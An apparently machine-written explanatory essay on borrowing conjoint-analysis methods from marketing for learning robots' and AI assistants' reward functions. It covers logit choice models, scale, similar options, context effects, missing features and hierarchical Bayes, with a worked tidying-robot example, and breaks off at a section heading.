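# Using consumer preference measurement to personalize what robots and AI assistants aim for

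## What a conjoint study measures and what a personal robot must learn

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for estimating how much each feature of a product or service adds to people's preference for it. Respondents judge whole products, and the researcher uses those judgements to estimate a number for each feature. Companies use the numbers to design and price products, health economists to compare treatments, and political scientists to study how voters weigh candidates. Reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and AI. A robot shows a person different ways of doing a task, the person picks one, and an algorithm uses such picks to estimate a reward function, the numerical objective that the robot then tries to maximize. Both methods estimate a set of weights from a small number of choices. Marketing researchers have used conjoint analysis since the early 1970s, so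 robot designers might be able to borrow their techniques and avoid their mistakes.

### From measurement theory to choice surveys

The word "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology. People measure length by addition, since two one-metre rods placed end to end make two metres. According to the short historical note *Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist Norman Campbell held in 1920 that this possibility of physical addition separates the properties we can measure perfectly from those we cannot. Preferences seem to belong to the second group, because nobody can place two of them end to end. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that the order in which a person ranks combinations of attributes can be enough to measure her preferences for each attribute. Suppose she ranks every combination of a machine's noise and speed. If she ranks quieter above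 louder at every speed, and faster above slower at every noise level, and her ranking meets some further consistency conditions, then we can assign numbers to the noise levels and speeds so that their sums reproduce her whole ranking.

Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, saw that this might explain how buyers make complicated purchases, according to the Quirk's article *A short history of conjoint analysis*. He and Vithala Rao published the idea in 1971. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Green described the paper as a first attempt to explore the technique for marketing research and reported that industry had since produced hundreds of applications. In the early studies, respondents sorted or rated cards that each described a complete product. Researchers then used regression on the ranks or ratings to estimate part-worths, which measure how much each level of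 an attribute adds to a person's utility.

*Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (Louviere, Flynn and Carson, 2010) points out that people generally violate at least one of the axioms, and that the original theory has no account of error, so researchers cannot use it to decide how many violations are too many. Random utility theory, which comes from a separate tradition, does account for error. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the utility of an option is U = V + ε, where V is a systematic part explained by the option's attributes and ε is a random part the researcher cannot see. A person chooses the option with the highest utility, so a researcher can predict the probability of a choice but not the choice itself. The economist Daniel McFadden extended this model from pairs to larger sets of options. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined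 it with the designed product profiles of conjoint analysis and had respondents choose between profiles instead of rating them. Marketing researchers call this method choice-based conjoint, and it is now the standard form of conjoint analysis.

Louviere and his co-authors prefer the name "discrete choice experiment" to "conjoint" because, they argue, the random utility model is a theory of human behaviour, while conjoint measurement is a theory about numbers. The dispute is partly about labels, but the random utility model is what marketing and robotics have in common. Roboticists use this model, which allows for noisy answers, and do not test Luce and Tukey's axioms of conjoint measurement.

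### One study from start to finish

Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, built a free platform for conjoint surveys and tried it out by asking 55 people what kind of care robot they would prefer in a home that supports older or disabled residents.

A conjoint study begins with a list of attributes and a set of levels for each. Brauner used four attributes with three levels each; size, for example, could be small, medium or large, and the robot could move on wheels, legs or tracks. The textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* recommends that a firm include only attributes it can act on, keep their number down so that respondents do not tire, and choose levels it could offer.

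Four attributes with three levels each make 81 possible robots and 3,240 possible pairs, too many to show anyone. The researcher selects a small subset in which the attributes vary as independently as possible. If every large robot in the survey also ran on tracks, the researcher couldn't tell a dislike of large robots from a dislike of tracks. Brauner's software searches for the subset that gives the most precise preference estimates.

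In the choice tasks that followed, each respondent saw eight pairs of robots and clicked on the one they preferred from each. Most surveys present the options as columns in a table, but these respondents saw only pictures, which an image-generating model had produced from the attribute levels.

The researcher estimates part-worths from the choices. The part-worths for size were +0.83 for medium, −0.34 for large and −0.48 for small. Those for locomotion were +0.33 for wheels, +0.25 for legs and −0.58 for tracks. The part-worths within each attribute sum to zero, apart from rounding, so a positive value means people liked that level better than the average of the three.

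Adding up each robot's part-worths predicts which one people will choose. Suppose a medium robot on tracks and a small one on wheels are otherwise the same. The medium robot scores 0.83 − 0.58 = 0.25 and the small one −0.48 + 0.33 = −0.15, so the medium robot is the predicted choice even though people dislike tracks. Much of the method's usefulness comes from predicting choices between combinations that respondents have never seen, but this assumes that part-worths add up. Louviere and colleagues stress that the compact designs used in most published studies cannot test that assumption. If tracks bothered people only on large robots, the sum above would be wrong, and data from a compact design would not reveal the error.

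Brauner's study is a proof of concept, and its results are averages across 55 people who looked at pictures. The generated pictures also contain details that no attribute controls, and those details may have influenced what people clicked.

### How a robot learns a reward function

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes learning rewards from human preferences as a widely used way to fit a robot's behaviour to its users' expectations. Bıyık's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), sets out the procedure in detail. A person compares trajectories, which are sequences of the robot's states and actions. The designer describes each trajectory by a few features, which correspond to a conjoint study's attributes. In the simplest and most common version, the reward of a trajectory is the sum of its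 features, each multiplied by a weight. These weights are equivalent to part-worths, and the robot must learn them.

An invented example will make this concrete. A robot tidies its owner's study every evening, and its runs differ in three attributes.

| Attribute | Level the owner prefers | Other level | Part-worth of the preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | quiet | loud | 1.0 |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 0.6 |
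| Papers on the desk | left untouched | moved | 1.8 |

With the less preferred levels set at zero, a quiet 40-minute run that leaves the papers alone is worth 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8 to this owner. A quiet 20-minute run that moves them is worth only 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Being both quiet and fast doesn't make up for moving the papers, because leaving them alone is worth 1.8 by itself.

The robot has to find this out by asking. In a preference query it shows or describes two runs, and the owner picks one. Bıyık's robot keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, which he calls a belief, and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

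new belief in w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief in w

Suppose the robot considers only two possible owners and assigns them equal probability. One has the weights in the table. The other cares more about speed, with weights of 0.6 for quiet and 1.0 for the shorter run. The robot offers a choice between a quiet run of 40 minutes and a loud run of 20, with the papers untouched in both. Under the usual choice model, the quiet-loving owner would pick the quiet run about 60% of the time and the speed-loving owner about 40%. If the owner picks the quiet run, the probability of the quiet-loving owner rises from 50% to 60%. A second such answer raises it to 69%. A real system considers a whole range of weights at once but learns at a similar pace. Bıyık says the method's main limitation is that each comparison gives little information, and much of his thesis is about choosing more informative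 queries.

Bıyık notes that the choice model behind those percentages is the multinomial logit. Marketing researchers most often start with the same model.

Asking for comparisons is useful because demonstrations can misrepresent what people want. Roboticists have long learned rewards from demonstrations, and Bıyık uses them as a starting point. But a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, and a clumsy demonstration doesn't show what the person intended. Even skilled demonstrations can mislead. Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

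### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about what people want. Stated preference is what a person says or chooses in a survey, or writes in an instruction. Revealed preference is what a person's choices show when those choices have real consequences, such as buying one product instead of another. Although a choice-based conjoint answer is a choice, it counts as stated preference because the respondent does not normally receive or pay for anything.

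A survey can measure preferences for a product that does not yet exist and so has no sales to analyse. It can also separate attributes that often come together in a real market, as when every powerful car is also expensive. Its weakness is hypothetical bias, the systematic difference between what people choose when the choice has no consequences and what they choose when it does.

A home robot can learn from both stated and revealed preferences. Its owner may write "keep the noise down", answer the robot's questions, and switch it off halfway through a loud run. The robot's questions don't fit neatly into the economists' division between the two. They resemble survey questions, but the robot may act on the answers that same evening, which gives the owner a reason to take them seriously that a respondent in a market survey often lacks.

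*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they valued in AI assistants' responses with what they rewarded. The study reanalysed a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first reported how important seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity, were to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Properties the survey had not mentioned, such as a response's length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the seven attributes. Imperfections in those measures may explain part of the gap. The stated priorities were still informative, because participants who prioritised an attribute did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. Chen and colleagues call the ratings revealed preferences, but they use the term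 more loosely than economists do, since a rating in a research study commits the rater to very little.

### Where the robot's task differs

A firm usually wants to know how many people will buy, and it can predict that well while being wrong about most individuals, as long as the errors cancel. Imagine that half of all owners want a robot on wheels and half want legs, with equal strength. A pooled model, which makes the same prediction for each person, would assign equal part-worths to wheels and legs and forecast the market split correctly, but it would predict any one owner's preference no better than chance. Marketing researchers also estimate individual part-worths, mostly by hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's part-worths together with the distribution of part-worths in the population. Still, an accurate forecast of market shares is weak evidence that the individual estimates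 behind it are accurate.

How much this matters depends on the attribute. When Bıyık estimated people's weights in a driving task, the weights differed widely for keeping to the centre of the lane and staying away from the edge of the road, but were very similar for speed and avoiding collisions. Where people's weights are similar, a robot could start from the population average and seldom be far wrong.

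Drawing up the list of attributes is a harder problem. Louviere and colleagues admit that neither their own method nor traditional conjoint analysis has a standard way to do it, even for products. *ConjointNet* (2025), which proposes adding neural networks to conjoint analysis, argues that the usual method handles explicit attributes such as size and colour but cannot learn a taste for implicit ones such as cuteness. Products at least come with a specification sheet, whereas behaviour does not, and Bıyık's basic method assumes that the designer already knows the relevant features. Suppose the tidying robot's designer had thought of noise and duration but not of papers. The robot could then learn both weights perfectly and still choose a quiet 20-minute run that moves everything on the desk, worth 1.6 to the owner, over a slower one that leaves the papers alone, worth 2.8. An omission of this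 kind occurred in Chen and colleagues' study, where response length mattered to participants but was missing from the questionnaire.

Products in a survey also have fixed attributes, whereas a robot's actions have uncertain results. A robot that takes a short cut through a crowded corridor usually saves time but occasionally hits someone. Tung and colleagues observe that most reward-learning methods assume people weigh such outcomes in proportion to their probability, although behavioural research shows that people give rare bad events extra weight. Their preliminary experiments on robots moving among people used preferences from risk-sensitive users. A learner that modelled this attitude to risk recovered reward functions with substantially lower regret than one that assumed proportional weighing. Regret here is the reward lost by acting on the recovered function.

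Finally, a robot keeps working long after a survey would have ended, and its owner may change in that time. After some weeks of having her papers moved, she may start putting them in a drawer, and her behaviour will then give the robot no sign that they ever mattered to her. She may start going out while it works and stop caring about noise. Her preferences may also depend on what the robot has just done, and Bıyık develops a separate model for this case, in which a person's weights shift with the history of the interaction. A robot also searches for the behaviour with the highest score, which may be unlike anything its owner compared. *Preference Measurement* warns firms against relying on part-worths outside the range of levels they studied. A firm can follow this advice by offering only products within the range, but a robot that plans its own actions needs some other safeguard.

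### Four questions about transfer

How useful marketing's experience is to a robot's designer depends on four things. The first is whether the statistical model still holds, with owners choosing between behaviours by something close to a weighted sum plus noise, as shoppers are assumed to choose between products. The second is whether the methods of estimation and question design transfer, so that a procedure that recovers a shopper's part-worths from a dozen answers works as well for an owner's. The third is whether failures such as hypothetical bias appear at a similar size when the option is a robot's behaviour or an assistant's reply. The fourth is whether the remedies that marketing researchers have devised for those failures still work.

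The answers need not agree. Even if the owner of the tidying robot chose exactly as the random utility model assumes, and the robot estimated her weights from her answers without error, it would still move her papers if she had said, in response to a hypothetical question, that she did not mind.

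## The choice model both fields use, and what it cannot tell apart

The multinomial logit is the formula that gives the 60% chance that the tidying robot's owner would pick a quiet 40-minute run over a loud 20-minute one. It has two weaknesses that matter for robots. It cannot distinguish a strong preference from consistent answering, and it predicts choices poorly when the options are similar, as a robot's possible movements nearly always are.

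### From utilities to probabilities

The random utility model adds a random term ε to each option's systematic utility V but does not specify where ε comes from. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) mentions poor elicitation and inconsistent preferences among the possible reasons for uncertainty about a person's utilities, and uses a single probability distribution to represent the uncertainty from all of them.

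The logit follows from one particular distribution, the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Each option gets its own independent draw. To find the probability that the owner picks option A, first hold A's random part at some value e. Option B then loses if its random part is below V(A) − V(B) + e, and the Gumbel formula gives the probability of that. If there are more rivals, we multiply the probabilities that each of them loses. Averaging the result over all possible values of e gives

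P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + …]

with one term in the denominator for each option. Researchers favour the Gumbel mostly because the average comes out so neatly. Normally distributed errors, which Thurstone used, give no such simple formula.

With only two options, the formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write it in the form that roboticists use, with a reward r in place of V and a rationality coefficient β:

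P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the better option rises toward 100%. Marketing researchers call β "scale". Roboticists call the model "Boltzmann rationality". *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Duncan Luce's work on choice in mathematical psychology, so the two fields arrived at the same formula in different ways.

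In the tidying example, the quiet 40-minute run is worth 1.0 + 1.8 = 2.8 and the loud 20-minute run is worth 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4. The difference is 0.4, so the model gives the owner a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.60 of choosing the quiet run. The 1.8 for untouched papers is in both sums and cancels, so the robot learns nothing from her answer about how much she values leaving her papers untouched.

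### Strong preferences and consistent answers look the same

The formula uses β only to multiply the rewards, so scaling β has the same effect as scaling every reward by the same factor.

| Part-worths (quiet, short, papers untouched) | Scale β | β × difference in utility | Probability of the quiet run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6, 1.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0, 0.6, 1.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 2.0, 1.2, 3.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
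| 1.0, 0.6, 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% |

The second and third rows describe two different people, one who has the original preferences but answers more consistently and one who cares twice as much about everything. Their choice probabilities are the same for this question and every other question the robot could ask, so no number of answers could tell them apart. In statistical terms, choices identify only the product of scale and part-worth, not the two factors separately.

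The ratios between part-worths are the same at every scale, so quiet always matters to this owner about 1.7 times as much as a short run (1.0 / 0.6). For a robot that serves one person and asks one kind of question, knowing these ratios is nearly enough, because the best run is also the same at every scale.

This becomes a problem when the robot compares or combines answers that differ in reliability. Suppose two people share the study, and one picks the quiet run 69% of the time and the other 55%. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both infers a utility difference of 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. If it then settles disagreements by adding up their rewards, the first person's preference counts four times as much. But the second person may care just as much and have answered less consistently because they were cooking at the time. If the robot instead fits one set of weights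 to both people's answers, the more consistent person has more influence on the weights.

Scale also matters commercially, and *The Strategic Implications of Scale in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, Eggers and Selove, 2019) is devoted to it. Scale can differ between a survey and a purchase, even when the same person makes both choices.

### When a robot misjudges reliability

Robots often learn from several kinds of feedback, and one formula can cover them all if we treat each kind as a choice. Someone who presses the stop button has chosen that moment over every other moment she could have pressed it, and someone who demonstrates a task has chosen her movement over all the others she could have made. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this approach to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. People are unlikely to be equally reliable at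 all of them, since steering a robot arm is harder than picking the better of two videos. Yet roboticists have usually either left β out, which sets it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues tested how fixing β in advance affects learning. They simulated people giving demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals in small grid worlds where the colours of the squares determined the reward. One version of the learner fixed β at 1. Another first estimated β in a calibration round, in which the simulated person pursued a reward that had been given to the learner. Calibration avoids the confound because, when the rewards are known, β can be estimated from how consistent the choices are. When the feedback was very noisy, the calibrated learner had much lower regret than the one with β fixed at 1, and did about as well as a learner given the true value.

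Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. The earlier example of a robot that considers only two possible owners, one who loves quiet and one who loves speed, and gives them equal odds shows why. If the owner loves quiet and her true β is 1, she will still pick the loud, fast run 40% of the time. After one such answer, a robot that assumes a β of 5 is 88% sure that she prefers speed, whereas with the correct β it would be only 60% sure. With an assumed β of 0.2, it would be only 52% sure, so it would need more questions but wouldn't jump to a wrong conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person never makes mistakes, her true reward function remains a best fit whatever β the robot assumes. If she makes one, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise robot designers to guess low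 when in doubt.

People also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes properly. Calibration still helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. The calibrated learner often did much worse than one that was given the exact bias.

The same study included seven real users. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, and the experimenters made the controls slippery so that demonstrating would be hard. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people pursuing assigned goals in a grid world are weak evidence about homes. Ghosal and colleagues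 admit that their calibration assumes we can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. An owner who agreed to pursue an invented goal might be more careless about it than about her own papers.

Even without calibration, a robot can estimate how much to trust one kind of feedback relative to another if it receives both from the same person. If the same part-worths lie behind her comparisons and her demonstrations, the weights estimated from one should be a constant multiple of those estimated from the other, and that multiple is the ratio of the two scales. The robot still can't determine either scale by itself. If the two sets of weights are not proportional, a difference in scale can't fully explain the mismatch.

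### How often people contradict themselves

Asking people the same question twice is a simple way to find out how noisy their answers are. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. They repeated eight published conjoint studies from political science, on subjects such as immigration, housing and candidates for office, with 3,289 new respondents. Each respondent answered five choice tasks and then saw the first one again, with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, respondents made the same choice 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The figure for individual studies ranged from 73.0% to 80.7%.

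The inconsistency seems to arise because trading several attributes off against each other is hard, not because people didn't care about the topics. In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues gave respondents both a conjoint experiment about candidates and ordinary questions about the same policies and parties, and repeated everything a week later. Respondents were consistent 79.5% of the time in the conjoint tasks and between 86.7% and 97.4% on the ordinary questions. Forgetting over days doesn't explain the inconsistency in the eight studies, because respondents gave their two answers only moments apart. None of the 9,472 respondents across all of Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing the repeated question.

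Clayton and colleagues turn the agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose each person has a true preference between two profiles and reports the opposite with probability τ. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

An agreement rate of 75% gives a τ of about 15%. These errors pull every choice share towards 50%, so they don't cancel out. The measured effect of an attribute on the share choosing a profile is only (1 − 2τ) times the true effect, and dividing by 1 − 2τ corrects it. At τ = 15%, this turns a measured effect of 10 percentage points into one of about 14. Researchers who have no repeated question can estimate the agreement rate by measuring agreement between pairs of tasks that differ in fewer and fewer attributes, then extrapolating to pairs that don't differ at all. In all eight studies, this estimate was close to the rate from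 repeated questions.

The method assumes that people make errors at the same rate whichever profiles they compare, which fits badly with the logit. Under the logit, errors should be common when two options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better. The owner who picks the quiet run 60% of the time should give the same answer twice only 52% of the time. If the two runs differed only in whether the robot moved her papers, a difference of 1.8, she should give the same answer twice about 76% of the time, much like the survey respondents.

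Clayton and colleagues looked for such variation and did not find it. They tested 48 combinations of news articles in two samples, and the agreement rates in one sample hardly predicted those in the other. But each rate was an average over people with different tastes. A pair that is nearly a tie for one reader may be an easy choice for another, so the average can be about the same for every pair even if each individual follows the logit. The variation that these averages hide is what matters for a robot with one owner, so it would be unwise to assume a constant error rate on this evidence.

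Reliability varied between people. Younger, non-white and male respondents often gave less consistent answers, and this pattern was stable across samples. Comparisons between groups therefore have the same problem as the comparison between the two people sharing a study. Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of differences between subgroups in the eight studies. About 82% became larger, 12% became smaller, and 5% changed sign. One of the original studies had found Republicans more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this finding.

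The correction matters mainly when a personal robot compares its owner with other people. Dividing all her estimated effects by the same number doesn't change their order or reveal which of her answers were mistakes. Repeating a question occasionally would let the robot estimate how noisy her answers are, but it would not resolve the scale confound, because an owner who contradicts herself may be careless or may have no strong preference between the runs.

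### Similar options

The logit has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B is exp(V(A)) / exp(V(B)), which depends only on those two options, so adding or removing a third does not change it.

Betancourt illustrates the difficulty with a well-known example. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. The logit has to keep the ratio of driving to taking the blue bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The probability of driving drops from 50% to 33%, but we would expect the commuter to still drive half the time.

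The tidying robot can run into the same problem. Suppose it offers the quiet run and two loud ones that differ only in which corner of the room the robot starts from. The logit probability of the quiet run falls from 60% to 43%, because each option has its own independent draw of ε. An owner in the mood for a quick job this evening should favour both loud runs, but the logit treats their errors as unrelated, which gives a loud run two separate chances to be chosen. Economists have models that let similar options share part of their error, such as the nested logit, but someone has to decide which options to group together.

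A robot that asks only about pairs never shows a third option, but a demonstration is treated as a choice from all the movements the person could have made. These movements form a continuum, so almost every one has many near-copies. A path across open floor has far more of them than a path squeezed between two obstacles, and the logit counts each near-copy as a separate option.

Bobu and colleagues proposed a repair for this. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many other trajectories have similar features:

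P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) / density of similar trajectories

When two loud runs count as the same, each gets half its former weight, and the probability of the quiet run goes back to 60%.

They tested the idea on 77 people recruited online, who saw a map with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to a goal. One group had a single path on each side of the obstacle, both equally long, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same left path but three similar ones on the right. The standard model predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did. The standard model was clearly wrong. LESS was closer, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to show that its prediction was right, and the true figure may well lie between the two predictions.

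Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. A computer can't list every path the arm might have taken, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths, and the robot's conclusion should not depend much on which paths are sampled. On the laptop task, with a single person's demonstration, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the standard model when the sample had 100 paths or fewer, and there was no difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent. A personal robot usually learns from one person, which favours LESS, but the experiment measured consistency and not accuracy, since nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

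### Decoys and compromises

Options that are not near-copies can also change people's minds. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a traveller choosing between Paris and London, both with free coffee. If 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% London, adding a third trip, to London without the coffee, might raise the share for London with coffee to 40%. Hardly anyone should want the third trip, but it can make London with coffee look better. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. In the logit, a new option can only take probability away from the others, so no part-worths can reproduce this effect. In the related compromise effect, an option gains when adding a more extreme one puts it in the middle. A 40-minute run may seem more reasonable to the owner when the robot also offers a 70-minute run.

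De Peuter and colleagues argue that people may have stable preferences for a robot to learn even if their choices depend on what else is on offer. They build on a theory by the psychologist Andrew Howes and others, in which a person can work out the value of each option only roughly, so it makes sense for her to rely partly on simple comparisons. For example, a trip to London with coffee is clearly better than the same trip without it, and she takes this as evidence that the trip with coffee is a good option. The calculations in this theory are too slow for practical use, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them.

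They compared the result with Bradley-Terry on four sets of human choices, about hotels, cars, rental properties and the shapes of voting districts. The better of their two versions fitted unseen choices better in every case. It lowered negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what people chose, by about 6% for hotels, 4% to 5% for districts and properties, and 1% for cars. On cars, an existing model that learns context effects directly from data did even better.

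The improvement in the inferred preferences could be much larger. For the voting districts, where people had picked the more compact of two shapes, the researchers also had full rankings from other participants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those rankings and 0 is chance, the ranking implied by Bradley-Terry scored 0.16 and the new model's scored 0.62, although the two models' fit to the choices differed by only about 2%. A model that predicts choices almost as well may therefore still infer the wrong preferences, and a robot has to act on the preferences. There were only six sets of districts to rank, and the researchers had built prior knowledge about human choice into the new model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But these were choices between pairs, so asking about only two options at a time does not by itself protect a robot from using the wrong model.

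It is less clear how much context effects matter in ordinary use. None of the four datasets involved a robot, and the designers of the hotel and property studies chose options to produce these effects. De Peuter and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may not appear in every set of queries.

### What the chooser expects to happen next

A product profile in a conjoint survey describes the whole product, but a robot often shows its owner only part of a task, such as the first minute of two tidying runs. Her choice then depends on what she expects to happen next. If the robot lifts her papers off the desk in one clip, she may approve because she expects it to dust underneath and put them back, or object because she expects the papers to end up on the floor.

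Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three ways for a robot to interpret such choices. The usual one assumes that people add up the reward in the clip and ignore everything after it. In their example, a robot's owner wants it to reach a treasure in a grid quickly, and the robot loses one point per step. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps. On the clips alone, A is better because the robot loses one point instead of two. But the left edge of the grid is a dead end, so a sensible owner would choose B.

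A second approach judges each action by how good it is compared with the best action available at that point. This takes the future into account, but it requires the owner's beliefs to be correct. Suppose she mistakenly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right beside the treasure. She therefore picks clip A. The robot's model correctly treats the left edge as a dead end and assumes that she does too, so the robot wrongly infers that she values being there.

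Marklund and Van Roy propose to score each clip by the reward it contains plus the owner's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow from the point where it ends:

score = reward in the clip + V(final state)

Here V stands for her expectations about the future. The robot estimates both the reward function and V from her choices. In the example, it would attribute the appeal of the left edge to V and correctly infer that she wants only the treasure. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, any reward function and V that together reproduce a person's choices between clips will give the right reward function for complete futures.

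These conditions limit how far the result applies in a home. The proof assumes that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade in the long run, which may hold for a moved chair but does not hold for a shredded letter. It also assumes that the robot knows her preference between every possible pair of clips. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, their method recovers the reward function efficiently from noisy choices, even when the simulated person's beliefs are wrong. Still, V can take a different value in every state, so the robot must learn many more numbers than the three part-worths in the tidying example. Showing complete runs, or telling the owner how each one ends, would avoid some of the problem.

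### What a missing feature does to the others

If the designer leaves papers off the list of features, the robot may also learn the wrong weights for everything else. Suppose its fast runs are fast because it sweeps the desk clear. Every 20-minute run then moves the papers, and every 40-minute run leaves them alone. Between two loud runs, the fast one is worth 0.6 to the owner and the slow one 1.8, so she picks the slow one 77% of the time. Because the robot tracks only noise and duration, it estimates that a short run has a part-worth of −1.2, when the true figure is +0.6. It will therefore choose slow runs even when a fast one would leave the papers alone.

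A robot's designer can vary attributes independently less freely than a conjoint researcher can, because the features of a movement physically depend on each other. For example, a faster movement tends to be noisier and less careful.

A missing feature does some harm even when it is independent of the features in the model. Suppose each run has an even chance of moving the owner's papers, regardless of how loud or fast the robot is. Across many choices between a quiet, slow run and a loud, fast one, the owner would pick the quiet run 57% of the time instead of 60%. The robot would infer a utility difference of about 0.3 when the true one is 0.4. It would treat her concern for her papers as random error and so underestimate her scale.

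*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unrecorded influences hidden context. It estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data is affecting people's judgements. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context in the training data and made the resulting models significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A tidying robot could detect in the same way that its list of features is incomplete, but someone would still have to work out that the missing feature is the papers.

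## Estimating one person's preferences from a few answers

Even with a complete list of features and the right choice model, a robot has only a few answers to learn from. *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis* (Chapelle and Harchaoui, 2004) uses eleven commercial surveys in which respondents answered between 6 and 15 questions about products with 13 to 28 attribute levels in total. Each level needs a part-worth, so the unknowns usually outnumber the answers. Researchers traditionally settled for estimating average part-worths across all respondents, which are of limited use to a robot with one owner.

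### Why a dozen choices are not enough

The robot learns from each answer which option the owner preferred, but not by how much. If the options never differ on some attribute, it learns nothing about the owner's preferences on that attribute, however many questions it asks. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this and concludes that the number of answers does not by itself determine how uncertain an estimate is.

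Consistent answers cause a different problem. Suppose the robot asks three times whether the owner prefers a run that leaves her papers alone to an otherwise identical one that moves them, and she says yes each time. Under the logit model, the probability of those three answers is 39% if the part-worth of untouched papers is 1, 68% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 5. Because the probability keeps rising with the part-worth, maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable, has no finite solution, and the robot would conclude that only her papers matter to her.

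In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately created an extreme case. They trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts for ten annotators with simulated preferences, three of whom always preferred the shorter of two summaries. For those three, the model wrote nothing. Li and colleagues count this as correct, since an empty summary is as short as possible. But a real person who always picked the shorter summary would probably not want an empty one.

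### How hierarchical Bayes uses other people's answers

Hierarchical Bayes assumes that each person probably has something in common with everyone else. The version that Chapelle and Harchaoui describe, which is standard in marketing, has two levels. The lower level is the logit, with a separate set of part-worths wᵢ for each person i. The upper level describes how part-worths vary across the population:

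wᵢ ~ Normal(α, Σ)

The vector α holds the population's average part-worths. The diagonal of the matrix Σ holds the variance of each part-worth across people, and the other entries show how pairs of part-worths vary together. If owners who value quiet also tend to care about their papers, an answer about noise will also shift the robot's estimate for papers.

The model also needs priors, which are assumptions about α and Σ made before seeing any data. The prior for α is usually flat, which makes every average equally plausible. For Σ, researchers use the inverse Wishart distribution, a standard choice for covariance matrices.

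No formula gives the resulting distribution of part-worths, so software draws samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the possible values but visits more probable ones more often.

1. Start with a guess for α, Σ and everyone's part-worths.
2. Draw a new α from a normal distribution centred on the average of everyone's current part-worths.
3. Draw a new Σ that reflects how widely the current part-worths spread around α.
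4. For each person, propose a small random change to her part-worths. Calculate how probable her answers would be under the new values, and multiply by how common such values are in the population. If this product is higher than before, accept the change. If it is lower, accept with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and average the rest.

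Step 4 prevents the runaway estimate. A part-worth of 50 for untouched papers would explain the owner's three answers perfectly, but hardly anyone in the population has such a value, so the software would almost never accept it. The spread of the samples also shows how uncertain the answers leave each part-worth.

### Shrinkage in numbers

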